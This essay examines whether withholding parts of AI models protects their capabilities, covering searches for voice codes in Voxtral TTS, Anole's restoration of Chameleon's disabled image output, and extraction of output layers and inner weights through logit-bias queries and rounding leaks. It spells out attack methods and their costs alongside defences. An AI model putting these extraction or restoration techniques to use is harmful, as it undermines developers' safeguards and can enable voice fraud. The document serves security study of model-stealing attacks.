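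The search could fall short in at least two ways. It might end with a code that reproduces the recording badly, which more computing could improve. Or the code might reproduce the recording well but be unlike those the backbone was trained on, the same gap that a decoder test leaves with MegaTTS 3. The cloned voice might then drift from the target, and a longer search for a closer match to the recording might not help. Outsiders could measure the total loss in quality by cloning the same voices through Mistral's paid service and asking listeners to compare the results.

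### Paying for each voice or paying once

Training a replacement encoder takes a lot of computing, but using it afterwards takes almost none. Searching needs no training, but the attacker has to repeat it for every new voice. If, for illustration, training an encoder took 300 hours of computing and searching took one hour per voice, searching would take less computing for anyone who wanted fewer than 300 voices.

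Withholding the encoder therefore hinders mass cloning more than targeted cloning. At an hour per voice, a website that lets any visitor clone a voice could serve only 24 people a day from one such laptop, and few visitors would wait that long. A fraudster who wants to imitate one person's daughter needs only one voice and can wait an hour for it.

The attacker needs to run the search only once per voice, because the model can then use the resulting code to speak any text in that voice. The code is a file of about two kilobytes, so people can share a politician's code as easily as a replacement encoder. The hour of computing protects private individuals more, because nobody has shared their codes, but it is a small obstacle for someone with a reason to target them. Working out the method took skill, but others don't have to repeat that work because the article's source code is public.

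Withholding the encoder gives close to zero protection against cloning a single voice, by the measure introduced at the start, which compares the extra work caused by the missing part with the work of starting from scratch. Searching for the code takes an hour on a laptop, while starting from scratch means training a system of about 4 billion parameters. This assumes that the searched code gives a clone as good as the real encoder's, which nobody has shown. If the clone is clearly worse, withholding the encoder still keeps attackers from getting the encoder's higher quality. For 10,000 voices, the search would take more than a year on one machine, so an attacker would do better to train an encoder or use another model.

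Qwen3-TTS, which clones voices without any workaround, came out two months before Voxtral TTS. Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, recommends the small version of Qwen3-TTS, a download of only 2.5 gigabytes, for home voice assistants. With other models available, few people had reason to search for a Voxtral code for an hour.

Mistral has since withheld more. In October 2026 it introduced a successor family, Voxtral 3, with a new text-to-speech model. Mistral's *Voxtral 3* says organisations can run the family on Mistral's servers or their own, but Bartlett found no weights for the public to download, unlike with every earlier Voxtral release. Without a public decoder, outsiders cannot run this kind of search on the new model. Mistral's documentation page *Voxtral TTS* lists the older model as deprecated since 31 October, but the search still works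 on copies already downloaded.

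## Chameleon: a model released with image generation disabled

ByteDance, Kyutai and Mistral each withheld the part that lets a speech model take in new voices, while Meta withheld a type of output. Its Chameleon model could read and produce both text and pictures, but the version it released in June 2024 could read both and produce only text. The following month, researchers in Shanghai published a version that they had trained for about half an hour to produce pictures again.

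### Pictures as tokens

A language model writes by choosing one token after another from its vocabulary, and Chameleon makes pictures the same way. A separate image tokenizer, with an encoder and a decoder, translates between pictures and tokens. According to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024), it turns a 512-by-512-pixel picture into tokens from a fixed list of 8,192. Each picture takes 1,024 tokens, so each token covers about 16 by 16 pixels. The rest of the model treats these tokens as additional words.

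*Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) describes Chameleon as similar in design to Llama 2, Meta's earlier language model, and trained from scratch on around 10 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. During training, the model predicted the next token at every position, whether it represented text or part of an image. To generate an image, the complete model predicts 1,024 image tokens one after another, and the decoder turns them into a picture.

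The model therefore needs three components to generate an image: the inner layers to predict what comes next, the output layer's rows for image tokens to score the codes, and the decoder to produce the pixels.

### What Meta held back

In its announcement of 18 June 2024, *Sharing new research, models, and datasets from Meta FAIR*, Meta described the two released models, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, as safety tuned and limited to text output. It acknowledged that "risks remain", without specifying them, and said it was not releasing the image generation model "at this time". It hoped outside researchers would use the released models to design ways of detecting and reducing those risks. In the version for general readers, *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024), Meta said only that it was releasing "key components", and described Chameleon as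 able to output any combination of text and images.

Meta seems to have expected that someone would try to restore image generation. Its *Chameleon Research License* (2024) limits the model to non-commercial research and forbids users to "enable functionality disabled by Meta". The model's acceptable use policy repeats the ban.

Neither the announcement nor the readme file in Meta's code repository explains how Meta disabled image output, so the details have to come from outsiders who examined the files. The release included the inner layers, since the public model could describe pictures. It also included the tokenizer's encoder, which vLLM's code for running Chameleon uses to convert each input picture into the same kind of tokens that the complete model would have produced when generating images.

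Sources conflict on whether Meta released the decoder. In *Where is the weight of vqmodel's decoder?*, a post on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, kowaides asked how to test the tokenizer, and somebody replied that Meta had not released the decoder and that another laboratory had trained one. However, in the readme for *Lumina-mGPT* (2024), an image generator that uses Chameleon's tokenizer, Alpha-VLLM told users to download the original tokenizer weights from Meta because Hugging Face's version of Chameleon lacked the decoder. That advice makes sense only if Meta's files contained the decoder. Most likely, Meta published it and Hugging Face's converted copy at first left it out.

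That leaves the output layer. In *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, a 2025 follow-up to the Shanghai work, Hu, Ma and colleagues plotted the layer's weights and found that the rows for image tokens looked abnormal, "as if noise has been added". This is their interpretation, and Meta has not described the change in its release documents. If they are right, the withheld component was less than half of one percent of the smaller model. There were 8,194 rows for image tokens (the 8,192 codes and two more, probably markers for the start and end of a picture). Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the smaller model's hidden dimension as 4,096, so the rows held 8,194 × 4,096, or about 33.6 million, parameters.

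### Half an hour of training

In *ANOLE*, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) restored image output in the 7-billion-parameter model by retraining only those rows, which contain fewer than 40 million parameters. They trained on 5,859 pictures from the art section of LAION-5B, a public collection of images. Training took about 30 minutes on eight A100 graphics processors. They named the result Anole and published its weights, training code and data.

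They judged the images by looking at examples. Their paper shows a steaming cup of coffee beside a croissant, dinosaurs in Times Square and an illustrated recipe for cooking eggs, and describes the images as high-quality and close to the instructions. It gives no score for image quality and no comparison with the complete Chameleon, which Meta had not released.

In the later study, Hu and colleagues found that Anole's pictures could look attractive while ignoring part of the request. A night view of a city lacked the requested pedestrians, and a figure that should have been holding a guitar was not. They also built a version by retraining every parameter and adding a second training objective. It scored just over 0.39 on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for. They called this comparable to the unreleased 7-billion-parameter model. Nobody seems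 to have measured how close the half-hour method came to that model.

Three passes through the images, the number Hu and colleagues gave when describing the method, come to about 18 million image tokens. Chameleon's original training used around 10 trillion tokens, more than 500,000 times as many. Restoring image generation took so little training compared with starting from scratch that withholding the image rows gave almost no protection against someone who would accept Anole's quality.

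Such a person could also have used Stable Diffusion, a public image generator available since 2022. Single models that could produce text and pictures in one sequence were still scarce in 2024. Chern and colleagues listed several open models that combined the two, but most relied on a separate image generator. If Meta was worried about harmful pictures in general, withholding Chameleon's image output might have made little difference even if Anole had failed.

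The licence did not prevent the work either, although on a plain reading it forbade what Chern and colleagues did. They do not discuss that clause in their paper. They thank the Chameleon team for publishing the model and place Anole under the same licence. They also warn that Anole's image generation had received no safety training. Meta had tuned the public model for safety in producing text, and this tuning was not designed for the image output that outsiders added. Anole was still in use in May 2025, when *Thinking with Generated Images* took it as the base model for research on systems that generate images as intermediate reasoning steps.

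### A capability and its outlet

A small example shows why so little training was enough. Suppose each of a model's hidden states is two numbers, and the model has only two image codes, one for sky and one for grass. Its inner layers produce (3, 0) just before a patch of sky and (0, 3) just before a patch of grass. The output layer's original rows are (1, 0) for sky and (0, 1) for grass, so the right code always scores 3 and the wrong one scores 0.

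Now the developer replaces the rows with arbitrary numbers, (0.2, 0.9) for sky and (0.8, 0.1) for grass. Where sky should come next, the code for sky scores 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the code for grass scores 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the model generates grass instead of sky.

An outsider can use any photograph to help repair the rows. The released encoder turns the photograph into codes, and the released inner layers produce the hidden state that precedes each code. The outsider pairs each hidden state with the code that should follow it, then trains the rows until the correct codes score highest. The inner layers need no change because they already produce different hidden states for sky and grass, (3, 0) and (0, 3). If the inner layers had produced (1, 1) for both, no choice of rows could have repaired the model, since identical hidden states always lead to identical scores.

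The capability in this example is the inner layers' ability to predict what comes next. The output rows only put the result into a usable form. If a developer withholds only those rows, the capability remains in the released layers, and an outsider can use it by attaching a replacement. To withhold the capability itself, the developer would have to keep back the inner layers or change them so that they can no longer make the prediction.

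In Chameleon, the pairs were easy to get. Chern, Su and colleagues note on Anole's project page that the 5,859 pictures contain about 6 million image tokens. That is an average of more than 700 examples per code. Because ordinary pictures supplied the correct answers, this substitution didn't need the complete model's outputs, which an attacker would need to calculate an output layer from its logits.

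### Did the pictures teach the skill anew?

Another possible explanation for Anole's success is that Chameleon's inner layers held little knowledge of how to draw, and the training pictures supplied it. In that case, the episode would show that teaching a model to draw takes few resources, but it would tell us little about whether withholding an output component protects a capability.

The best evidence against this is that Hu and colleagues trained the same rows on only four pictures, all of human faces, and the resulting model could also draw camels, dogs, wine glasses and valleys. Four portraits cannot teach a model what a camel looks like, so the model must already have had that knowledge.

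The experiment also raises the question of whether Meta should have deleted the rows instead of adding noise to them. Four pictures contain 4,096 tokens, so at least half of the 8,192 codes never occurred in the training data, and training raises a code's score only where that code is the right answer. Either the model drew its camels with the codes that occur in faces, or the damaged rows still contained some of their original values. If the second is true, deleting the rows would have been somewhat safer, though probably not much, given how many examples a few thousand pictures provide. No published test settles this.

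Training on more images brought little improvement. Hu and colleagues enlarged the training set to 30,000 high-quality images, then added another 100,000 made with the commercial image generator Midjourney. Some details improved, such as faces and waterfalls, but the model still didn't follow instructions fully. It remained good at some subjects and weak at others, even when the new images included examples of the weak ones. If the model had been learning to draw from the images, it should have improved at those subjects as examples accumulated. Hu and colleagues concluded that training the output layer can bring out abilities already present in the inner layers but adds little to them.

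They also applied the same light training to the larger Chameleon model. Its pictures were more detailed and followed the prompts more closely, and it scored about 10% higher on GenEval. Since both models received the same training, the difference probably came from what each had learned before its release.

*Liquid* (2024) describes teaching image output to Gemma-7B, a language model trained only on text. The researchers used Chameleon's image tokenizer and 60 million training items, about 10,000 times as many as Anole's. This ratio overstates the difference in data needed, because the 60 million included text meant to preserve the model's language skills, and the researchers did not look for the smallest dataset that would work. A fairer test would retrain only the image rows of a text-only model such as Gemma on Anole's 5,859 pictures. If that model generated poor images, Chameleon's earlier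 training would be the only plausible source of Anole's ability to generate images. Neither Chern and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues report such a test, though the four-face result makes its outcome fairly predictable.

When Hu and colleagues retrained all of Chameleon's parameters on the same 6,000 pictures, the model produced only stripes. If the inner layers could already generate images, changing them to fit a few thousand pictures could easily have damaged that ability. In later attempts at full retraining, the training error fell from 5 to 0.005 while the pictures became chaotic, a problem the added training objective was meant to correct. An attacker who retrained the whole model would have done worse than one who correctly guessed that only the last step needed repair.

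### When the damage reaches the inner layers

Research on image-reading models gives some idea of how well light training can repair deeper damage. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) describes an experiment on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answer questions about images but do not generate them. The researchers made each model stop processing image tokens after a chosen layer, then fine-tuned it to behave like the original.

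Captioning largely recovered with fine-tuning at most cut-off points. Answering questions about charts, which requires precise detail, improved but did not fully recover when the cut came in the earliest layers, because the models had lost part of the processing itself. An attacker who needed only a rough understanding of a picture would still have recovered most of what the cut removed. The fine-tuning was also light. It used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's existing weights, so more extensive fine-tuning might have restored more.

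Removing Chameleon's ability to generate images from its inner layers would have been difficult without harming the abilities Meta wanted to publish, because the same layers both read and predict images. Meta could instead have trained a separate model to read images without having to predict image tokens. LLaVA takes roughly this approach, passing the output of a separate image encoder into a language model. Such a model would probably have had no comparable image generation ability for outsiders to restore, but researchers could not have used it to study how one network learns to handle text and images together.

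## The output layer of a language model, recovered from logits

Chern and colleagues repaired Chameleon's output layer by training it on ordinary pictures. If a developer also runs the complete model as a service and returns logits, an outsider can calculate the output layer instead of training a replacement. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues calculated the output layers of two OpenAI models, even though OpenAI had released no part of either. The calculation is simpler and its result is more useful when the rest of the model is public.

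### Many logits from few numbers

In LLaMA 7B, the output layer is a fixed matrix W that turns a hidden state of 4,096 numbers into 32,000 logits. Those 4,096 numbers determine every logit, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

Adding a fourth word, "bread", to the toy model with "Paris", "Rome" and "cheese" is enough to show this. Prompt A, "The capital of France is", has the hidden state (2, 1), prompt B has (1, −1), and prompt C has (4, −1).

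| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Rome | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| cheese | (1, −2) | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| bread | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can check whether list C is a mixture of the other two, meaning a times list A plus b times list B. The logits for "Paris" give 3a + 0b = 3, so a = 1. Those for "Rome" give a − b = −1, so b = 2. The mixture is then 0 + 2×3 = 6 for "cheese" and 1 + 2×2 = 5 for "bread", and both values match list C. This match would be very unlikely if the four logits could take any values. Every further prompt also produces a mixture of lists A and B, so the outsider can conclude that h = 2.

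In general, let Q be the table of logits, with one column per prompt, and let H hold the hidden states of the same prompts. Then Q = W · H. The rank of Q is the largest number of its columns none of which is a mixture of the others, and it cannot exceed h. It reaches h once the outsider has tried h prompts with sufficiently varied hidden states, and adding more prompts does not raise it further.

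### From the rank to the layer

Real logits contain small rounding errors, so no list is an exact mixture of others. Carlini and colleagues deal with this by using the singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a table of numbers into independent patterns and measures the strength of each. It rewrites the table as

Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ

The columns of U are the patterns, Σ contains their strengths (the singular values) in decreasing order, and Vᵀ gives the amount of each pattern in each prompt's logits. The singular values after the first h are tiny and come only from rounding, so the outsider finds h by looking for the sharpest drop.

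The same decomposition also yields the output layer. Keeping only the first h patterns gives W · H = U · Σ · Vᵀ. Multiplying both sides by V cancels Vᵀ on the right, because Vᵀ · V is the identity matrix, which changes nothing:

U · Σ = W · (H · V) = W · G

The outsider can calculate the left side and therefore knows W multiplied by G, an unknown h-by-h matrix.

The toy model shows what G leaves uncertain. The outsider can use lists A and B as the two columns of a candidate layer, with rows (3, 0), (1, −1), (0, 3) and (1, 2). This layer is the true W multiplied by a G with rows (2, 1) and (1, −1). With it, the hidden states for the three prompts are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), and every logit is unchanged. For example, the logit for "bread" after prompt C is still 1×1 + 2×2 = 5.

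Different choices of G give the same logits, so, as Carlini and colleagues proved, nobody can find W exactly from logits alone. Most language models, however, rescale the hidden state to a standard length just before the output layer. In principle, this narrows G down to rotations and reflections, which removes about half of its h² unknown numbers. The calculation is too slow for large models, and the researchers demonstrated it only on a model with 14 million parameters.

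### Tests on open and commercial models

Carlini and colleagues first tried the method on open models, where they could compare the results with the true values. The last column of the table shows the typical error in one parameter of W with the best-fitting G.

| Model | True h | Recovered h | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 | 0.0006 |
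| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 | 0.00005 |

A layer of random starting values would have an error of about 0.02, at least 30 times that of the recovered layers. The method clearly missed only on GPT-2 Small, because about a dozen of that model's dimensions hardly vary and can't be distinguished from rounding errors at ordinary precision.

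To attack commercial services, the researchers first had to rebuild the full list of logits. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a "logit bias", a number between −100 and 100, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. A large bias could bring any token into the top five. The researchers could then take that token's log-probability and subtract both the bias and the log-probability of the most likely unbiased token, which gave the difference between the two tokens' original logits. Each query gave four such differences.

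With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the whole output layer of ada for about $4 and that of babbage for about $12. These older models have hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never confirmed before. Finding only the hidden dimension, h, cost $1 for ada and $2 for babbage, because it requires logits for slightly more than h tokens rather than the whole vocabulary.

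The researchers also found the hidden dimensions of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed the dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish them. To protect the weights, they did not extract those models' output layers, but estimated that doing so would cost under $2,000 for the instruct version and about $8,000 for the chat version. They deleted the attack data afterwards.

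### Two per cent of a model

The output layer of LLaMA 7B has 32,000 × 4,096, or about 131 million, parameters, some 2% of the model. Somebody who recovers it from a service still lacks the layers that turn a prompt into a hidden state, so the recovered layer has no input and provides no new capability. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to recover the next layer of a large model, although researchers have recovered inner layers of much smaller networks.

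The same logits do reveal other facts about a model. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same low-rank argument, which they describe in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of log-probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Since designers usually choose powers of two and faulty responses can only raise the apparent dimension, they guessed that the model's true width was 4,096. Most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters, though a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could have many more. The exact width remains unpublished, so the guess is hard to assess.

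Finlayson and colleagues also treat the set of logit lists that a model can produce as a signature. When they tested versions of the open model Pythia-70M saved at different points in its training, a list of logits fitted only the version that had produced it. This could help a developer enforce a licence. If a company sold access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use, and used secret instructions to hide its origin, an auditor could still recognise the model from its logits. The test can miss a violation, though, because slight fine-tuning changes the signature.

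Their other application helps attackers who use distillation, because it lets them obtain full lists of logits with fewer queries. In the toy model, the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" were enough to calculate those for "cheese" and "bread". Similarly, once somebody has worked out the patterns in a model's logits, h of the logits determine the rest. The patterns need working out only once, and anyone can share the result. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and h = 4,096, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that knowing the patterns reduces the number of queries needed for one full list from about 25,000 to about 800. They consider this a small danger because distillation was already possible, and argue that customers' ability to audit a service outweighs it.

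### What the defences cost

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it, and OpenAI and Google changed their services. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returns. The paper does not specify Google's change.

OpenAI's change made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. A customer who can bias tokens but sees only the token the model chooses can raise another token's bias until that token just overtakes the model's first choice. The bias needed equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query before the change. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost about ten times as much overall, which would raise the $2,000 estimate to roughly $20,000. That might deter a hobbyist, but it is unlikely to deter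 a competing company.

Removing logit bias would stop both versions, but customers use it to keep a model's output within a required format, block unwanted words and imitate fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggest offering a list of forbidden tokens instead, which would preserve some of these uses. Finlayson and colleagues agree that removal would work but think it could make a service much less useful.

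Other defences also have drawbacks. Adding noise to the logits makes them less accurate for everybody. Storing the parameters at lower precision, which also adds a little noise, made no meaningful difference in a test on LLaMA 7B. Limiting the number of biased queries per prompt requires the service to record every customer's queries, and an attacker can spread the work over many accounts. A developer could also insert another non-linear step before the logits, with more numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so that the logits no longer follow a low-rank pattern, but this would make the final layer enormous. Adding fake columns to W and feeding them random numbers takes less computation. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024, but it only misleads outsiders about the model's width.

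### When the rest of the model is public

The matrix G is unknown only because the outsider cannot see the hidden states. If the developer releases every layer except the last, anyone can run the released part on a prompt and read the hidden state directly.

In the toy model, the outsider now knows that prompts A and B have the hidden states (2, 1) and (1, −1). Let the unknown row for "Paris" be (p, q). Its logits for the two prompts were 3 and 0, so:

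2p + q = 3 and p − q = 0

The solution is p = 1 and q = 1, which matches the true row. Putting the logits for other words on the right-hand side of the same two equations gives (0, 1) for "Rome", (1, −2) for "cheese" and (1, −1) for "bread". The outsider has recovered W exactly, with no unknown G remaining.

If the service returns log-probabilities instead of logits, the outsider learns only the differences between rows, because softmax gives the same probabilities when every logit rises by the same amount. Setting the row for "Paris" to (0, 0) makes the others (−1, 0), (0, −3) and (0, −2). The resulting layer differs from the original but gives the same probabilities for every prompt.

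Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) carried out this attack on text classifiers in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*. Each classifier combined BERT, a public language model, with a private output layer for one task. One task was to classify a sentence as positive or negative. The other, called MNLI, was to choose which of three relations held between two sentences. The researchers tried two sizes of BERT, with hidden dimensions of 768 and 512.

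The experiments tested two ways of building the classifiers. In one, the developer froze BERT and trained only the output layer, so the public BERT produced the exact hidden states the private layer received. In the other, the developer also fine-tuned BERT privately, so the public version only approximated those hidden states. The table shows how often the classifier was right and how often the attacker's copy gave the same answer.

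| Task and model | Accuracy, BERT frozen | Copy agrees | Accuracy, BERT fine-tuned | Copy agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, larger BERT | 75% | 100% | 91% | 83% |
| Sentiment, smaller BERT | 70% | 100% | 87% | 79% |
| MNLI, larger BERT | 43% | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| MNLI, smaller BERT | 45% | 100% | 77% | 44% |

Keeping the output layer private gave no protection when BERT was frozen. For the sentiment task, 769 queries were enough to recover the layer for the larger model and 513 for the smaller. Each count is one more than the model's hidden dimension, because these output layers also add a fixed number to each logit. The queries were ordinary sentences of the kind the classifier was built for, so a service could not have told the attack from normal use.

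Fine-tuning BERT gave some protection for the sentiment task and much more for MNLI, where 44% agreement is not far above the 33% expected from guessing. It also made the classifiers more accurate, which gives developers another good reason to do it. But the developer is then withholding the fine-tuned BERT too, which is much more than the output layer. If the developer released it, the attacker would again have the exact hidden states, as when BERT was frozen.

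An attacker can also make up for some of the missing fine-tuning. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained the public model to imitate the service's answers, then used its improved hidden states to calculate the output layer. With 6,734 queries, the copies of six sentiment classifiers agreed with the originals on 90% to 95% of sentences. For MNLI, with 39,270 queries, agreement was between 41% and 76%. Most of the success came from the imitation, since calculating the output layer added at most about three percentage points to accuracy.

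### A newer design with a public encoder

Developers still propose designs of this kind. *Gecko* (2026) describes an image classifier that combines a public encoder with a private one-layer head. To test the head's protection, the researchers queried the classifier with unrelated photographs and trained copies on the probabilities it returned. After 6,400 queries, a copy with all its layers trainable reached 85.71% accuracy, compared with 95.48% for the original. A copy that kept the public encoder fixed and trained only its head reached 55.81%.

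The public encoder could still help an attacker, despite the second figure. The copy tested there had the same encoder and the same kind of head as the original, so some setting of its head would have matched the original perfectly, but training didn't find it. If Gecko's head is a plain linear layer, an attacker could solve for it as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues did, and the published test provides little evidence of how well the head would withstand that.

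The same calculation works for a large language model but has more unknowns, 131 million for an output layer the size of LLaMA 7B's. At four logit differences per query, the rate Carlini and colleagues achieved, an attacker would need about 33 million short queries. They put the number for babbage, whose output layer cost $12 to recover, at under 40 million. The price per query varies between services, but at similar prices, recovering a private output layer on a public model of this size would cost very little.

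### A rounding error that reveals the missing number

Adding the same number to every logit before softmax changes neither the probabilities nor the most likely token, so no output should reveal that number. But in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (October 2026) showed that a customer can sometimes find it by using logit bias and watching which token the model chooses.

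The method relies on how computers round numbers. They store each number with a fixed count of significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring values they can store widens as numbers grow. A computer that keeps three digits, for example, can store 9.54 but has to round 10.04 to 10.0.

Suppose two tokens have logits of either 9.50 and 9.00 or 9.00 and 8.50. The probabilities are the same in both cases because the difference is 0.50. A customer adds a bias of 0.50 to the first token and 1.04 to the second. With exact arithmetic, the second token would win by 0.04 in either case. In the case with lower logits, the totals are 9.50 and 9.54, so the second token wins. In the other case, they are 10.0 and 10.04, which the computer rounds to a tie. If the computer settles ties in favour of the first token, the customer needs only one word of output to tell the two cases apart.

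Real computers keep about seven digits of a number, and the gaps between the numbers they can store widen at powers of two. Chen and Gong proved that a customer can recover two logits exactly with at most 52 queries, if the customer knows roughly what range they lie in and the service repeats its calculation identically each time. Any one exact logit supplies the missing number for the whole list. The researchers tested a version of the attack that searched for the range, using saved logits from 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. It recovered an exact logit for 632 of 704 prompts, and for all 704 once they allowed larger biases on two of the models. They also ran a small Qwen model on their own servers with three common serving programs. The attack succeeded on all 128 prompts with each program and took about 119 queries on average.

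The researchers recovered a complete output layer, still up to G, only for a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and h = 64. This took between 1.4 and 2.7 million token choices. Finding the missing numbers took less than 2% of the work, and finding ordinary logit differences took nearly all the rest. They did not test any commercial service. On their own machines, the logits shifted slightly when they changed how many requests were processed together, so a busy service might be a harder target.

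A simple fix is to subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias, which removes the shared number before rounding can reveal it. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed every difference an attacker could have used and changed none of the model's choices under 9,216 random biases.

The shared number is of no use to a repurposing attacker because it never affects what the model produces. The finding matters more as a warning about proofs that a hidden quantity cannot be recovered, since such proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not perform.

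### What services return now

Some newer commercial models return less information than the models Carlini and colleagues attacked. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* says that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported in 2026 that gpt-5.4 returned the top 20 log-probabilities but that the same request failed on gpt-5.4-mini.

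Google officially introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. Users later reported that newer models did not return them. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user described an error message stating that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not support them. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported the same problem with two newer models, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities, and asked Google whether this was a fault or deliberate. These are individual users' reports, and neither covers GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

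It is unclear whether either company restricted log-probabilities for security, but the restrictions hurt honest customers too. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who used log-probabilities to judge how far to trust a model's answers had to stop doing so after switching to gpt-5-mini.

Restricting logit bias protects a private output layer less well when the rest of the model is public, because the attacker already knows the hidden state. If a service returns the top 20 log-probabilities, each answer gives 19 equations about the rows for those tokens. Other tokens enter the top 20 as the prompts change, so the attacker could recover much of the layer without using logit bias, though rare tokens would take longest. Neither Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues nor Carlini and colleagues tested this on a full vocabulary.

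If a service returned only text, exact recovery would be much harder, but an attacker could still train a substitute layer on ordinary text, as Chern and colleagues did with pictures. A private layer is better protected when examples of its correct outputs are hard to get, as they might be for a classifier trained on confidential medical records. The attacker would then have to collect their own labelled examples or get the answers from the service, which could limit or charge for them.

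## Inner layers of small networks, recovered by queries

An attacker can recover an output layer by solving linear equations because nothing non-linear lies between it and the logits. An inner layer is harder to recover because its results pass through further non-linear steps, which mix its effects with those of every later layer. Researchers have still recovered all the parameters of some small networks from their outputs, using the non-linear steps as clues.

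### A kink for every unit

Most of these networks consist of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a fixed number called the bias, and applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The smallest example has one input and one unit:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 1)

Below x = 0.5, the unit is off and the output is 0. Above 0.5, the unit is on and the output is 6x − 3. The graph is therefore two straight lines that meet in a kink at 0.5.

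An attacker who sees only the outputs can find this kink. The values f(0) = 0 and f(0.1) = 0 lie on a flat line, f(2) = 9 and f(2.1) = 9.6 lie on a line with a slope of 6, and the two lines meet at x = 0.5. The attacker now knows that the slope changes by 6 at that point, but not that the 6 comes from multiplying 3 by 2. The networks 6 · ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(6x − 3) produce exactly the same outputs. This symmetry lets the attacker use whichever version is convenient.

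When a unit has more than one input, the attacker can also use the kink to find the inputs' relative weights. If f(x, y) = 3 · ReLU(2x + 4y − 1), the slope changes by 6 when crossing the kink in the x direction and by 12 in the y direction, so the weight of y is twice that of x. If the attacker sets the weights to 1 and 2, the bias must be −0.5, because the weighted sum plus the bias is zero everywhere on the kink, including the point x = 0.5, y = 0.

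The kink doesn't show on which side the unit is active. The slope of 3 · ReLU(1 − 2x) is −6 below 0.5 and 0 above, so it also rises by 6 at 0.5, although this unit is active below 0.5 and inactive above. When many units contribute to one output, the attacker cannot tell from the kink alone which case applies. A wrong guess gives a wrong hidden state, which ruins the recovery of the next layer.

### From one hidden layer to several

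Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that this idea recovers a network with one hidden layer of h units. They assumed that the service returns gradients, as some services do to explain their decisions. The gradient jumps at each unit's kink, and the jump gives all of that unit's weights at once. The number of queries grows with h log h and doesn't depend on the number of inputs. If the service returns only ordinary outputs, the attacker has to estimate each gradient by changing one input at a time, which multiplies the number of queries by roughly the number of inputs. The proof also requires the units' weights to be linearly independent, which rules out layers with more units than inputs.

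Gradients also help an attacker who only wants to imitate a model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, reports that Milli and colleagues' copy of a small digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

Jagielski and colleagues adapted the method for one hidden layer into a working attack that uses ordinary outputs. The resulting copy agreed with the original on 100% of test samples, unlike the copies they had trained.

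Networks with more hidden layers are harder to recover because each kink could come from any layer. Rolnick and Körding (2019) found a way to tell the layers apart in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*. When a network has two inputs, a first-layer unit switches on along a straight line. Suppose two first-layer units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), and a second-layer unit switches on when 2 · ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) reaches 1. Where x and y are both positive, the second-layer unit switches on along the sloping line 2x + y = 1. Where x is negative, ReLU(x) is zero, so the line is flat at y = 1. The second-layer unit's line therefore bends where it crosses the first unit's line, x = 0, and the change in slope gives the ratio of the two weights.

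Rolnick and Körding proved that such bends usually reveal a network's architecture and all its hidden weights, up to the order of the units and the scaling symmetry. In practice, they recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers and the second layer of two-layer networks.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, made the attack far more precise and, for deeper networks, able to work with far fewer queries. They compared it to breaking a cipher by choosing messages and studying their encrypted versions. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, and nobody designs neural networks to withstand them.

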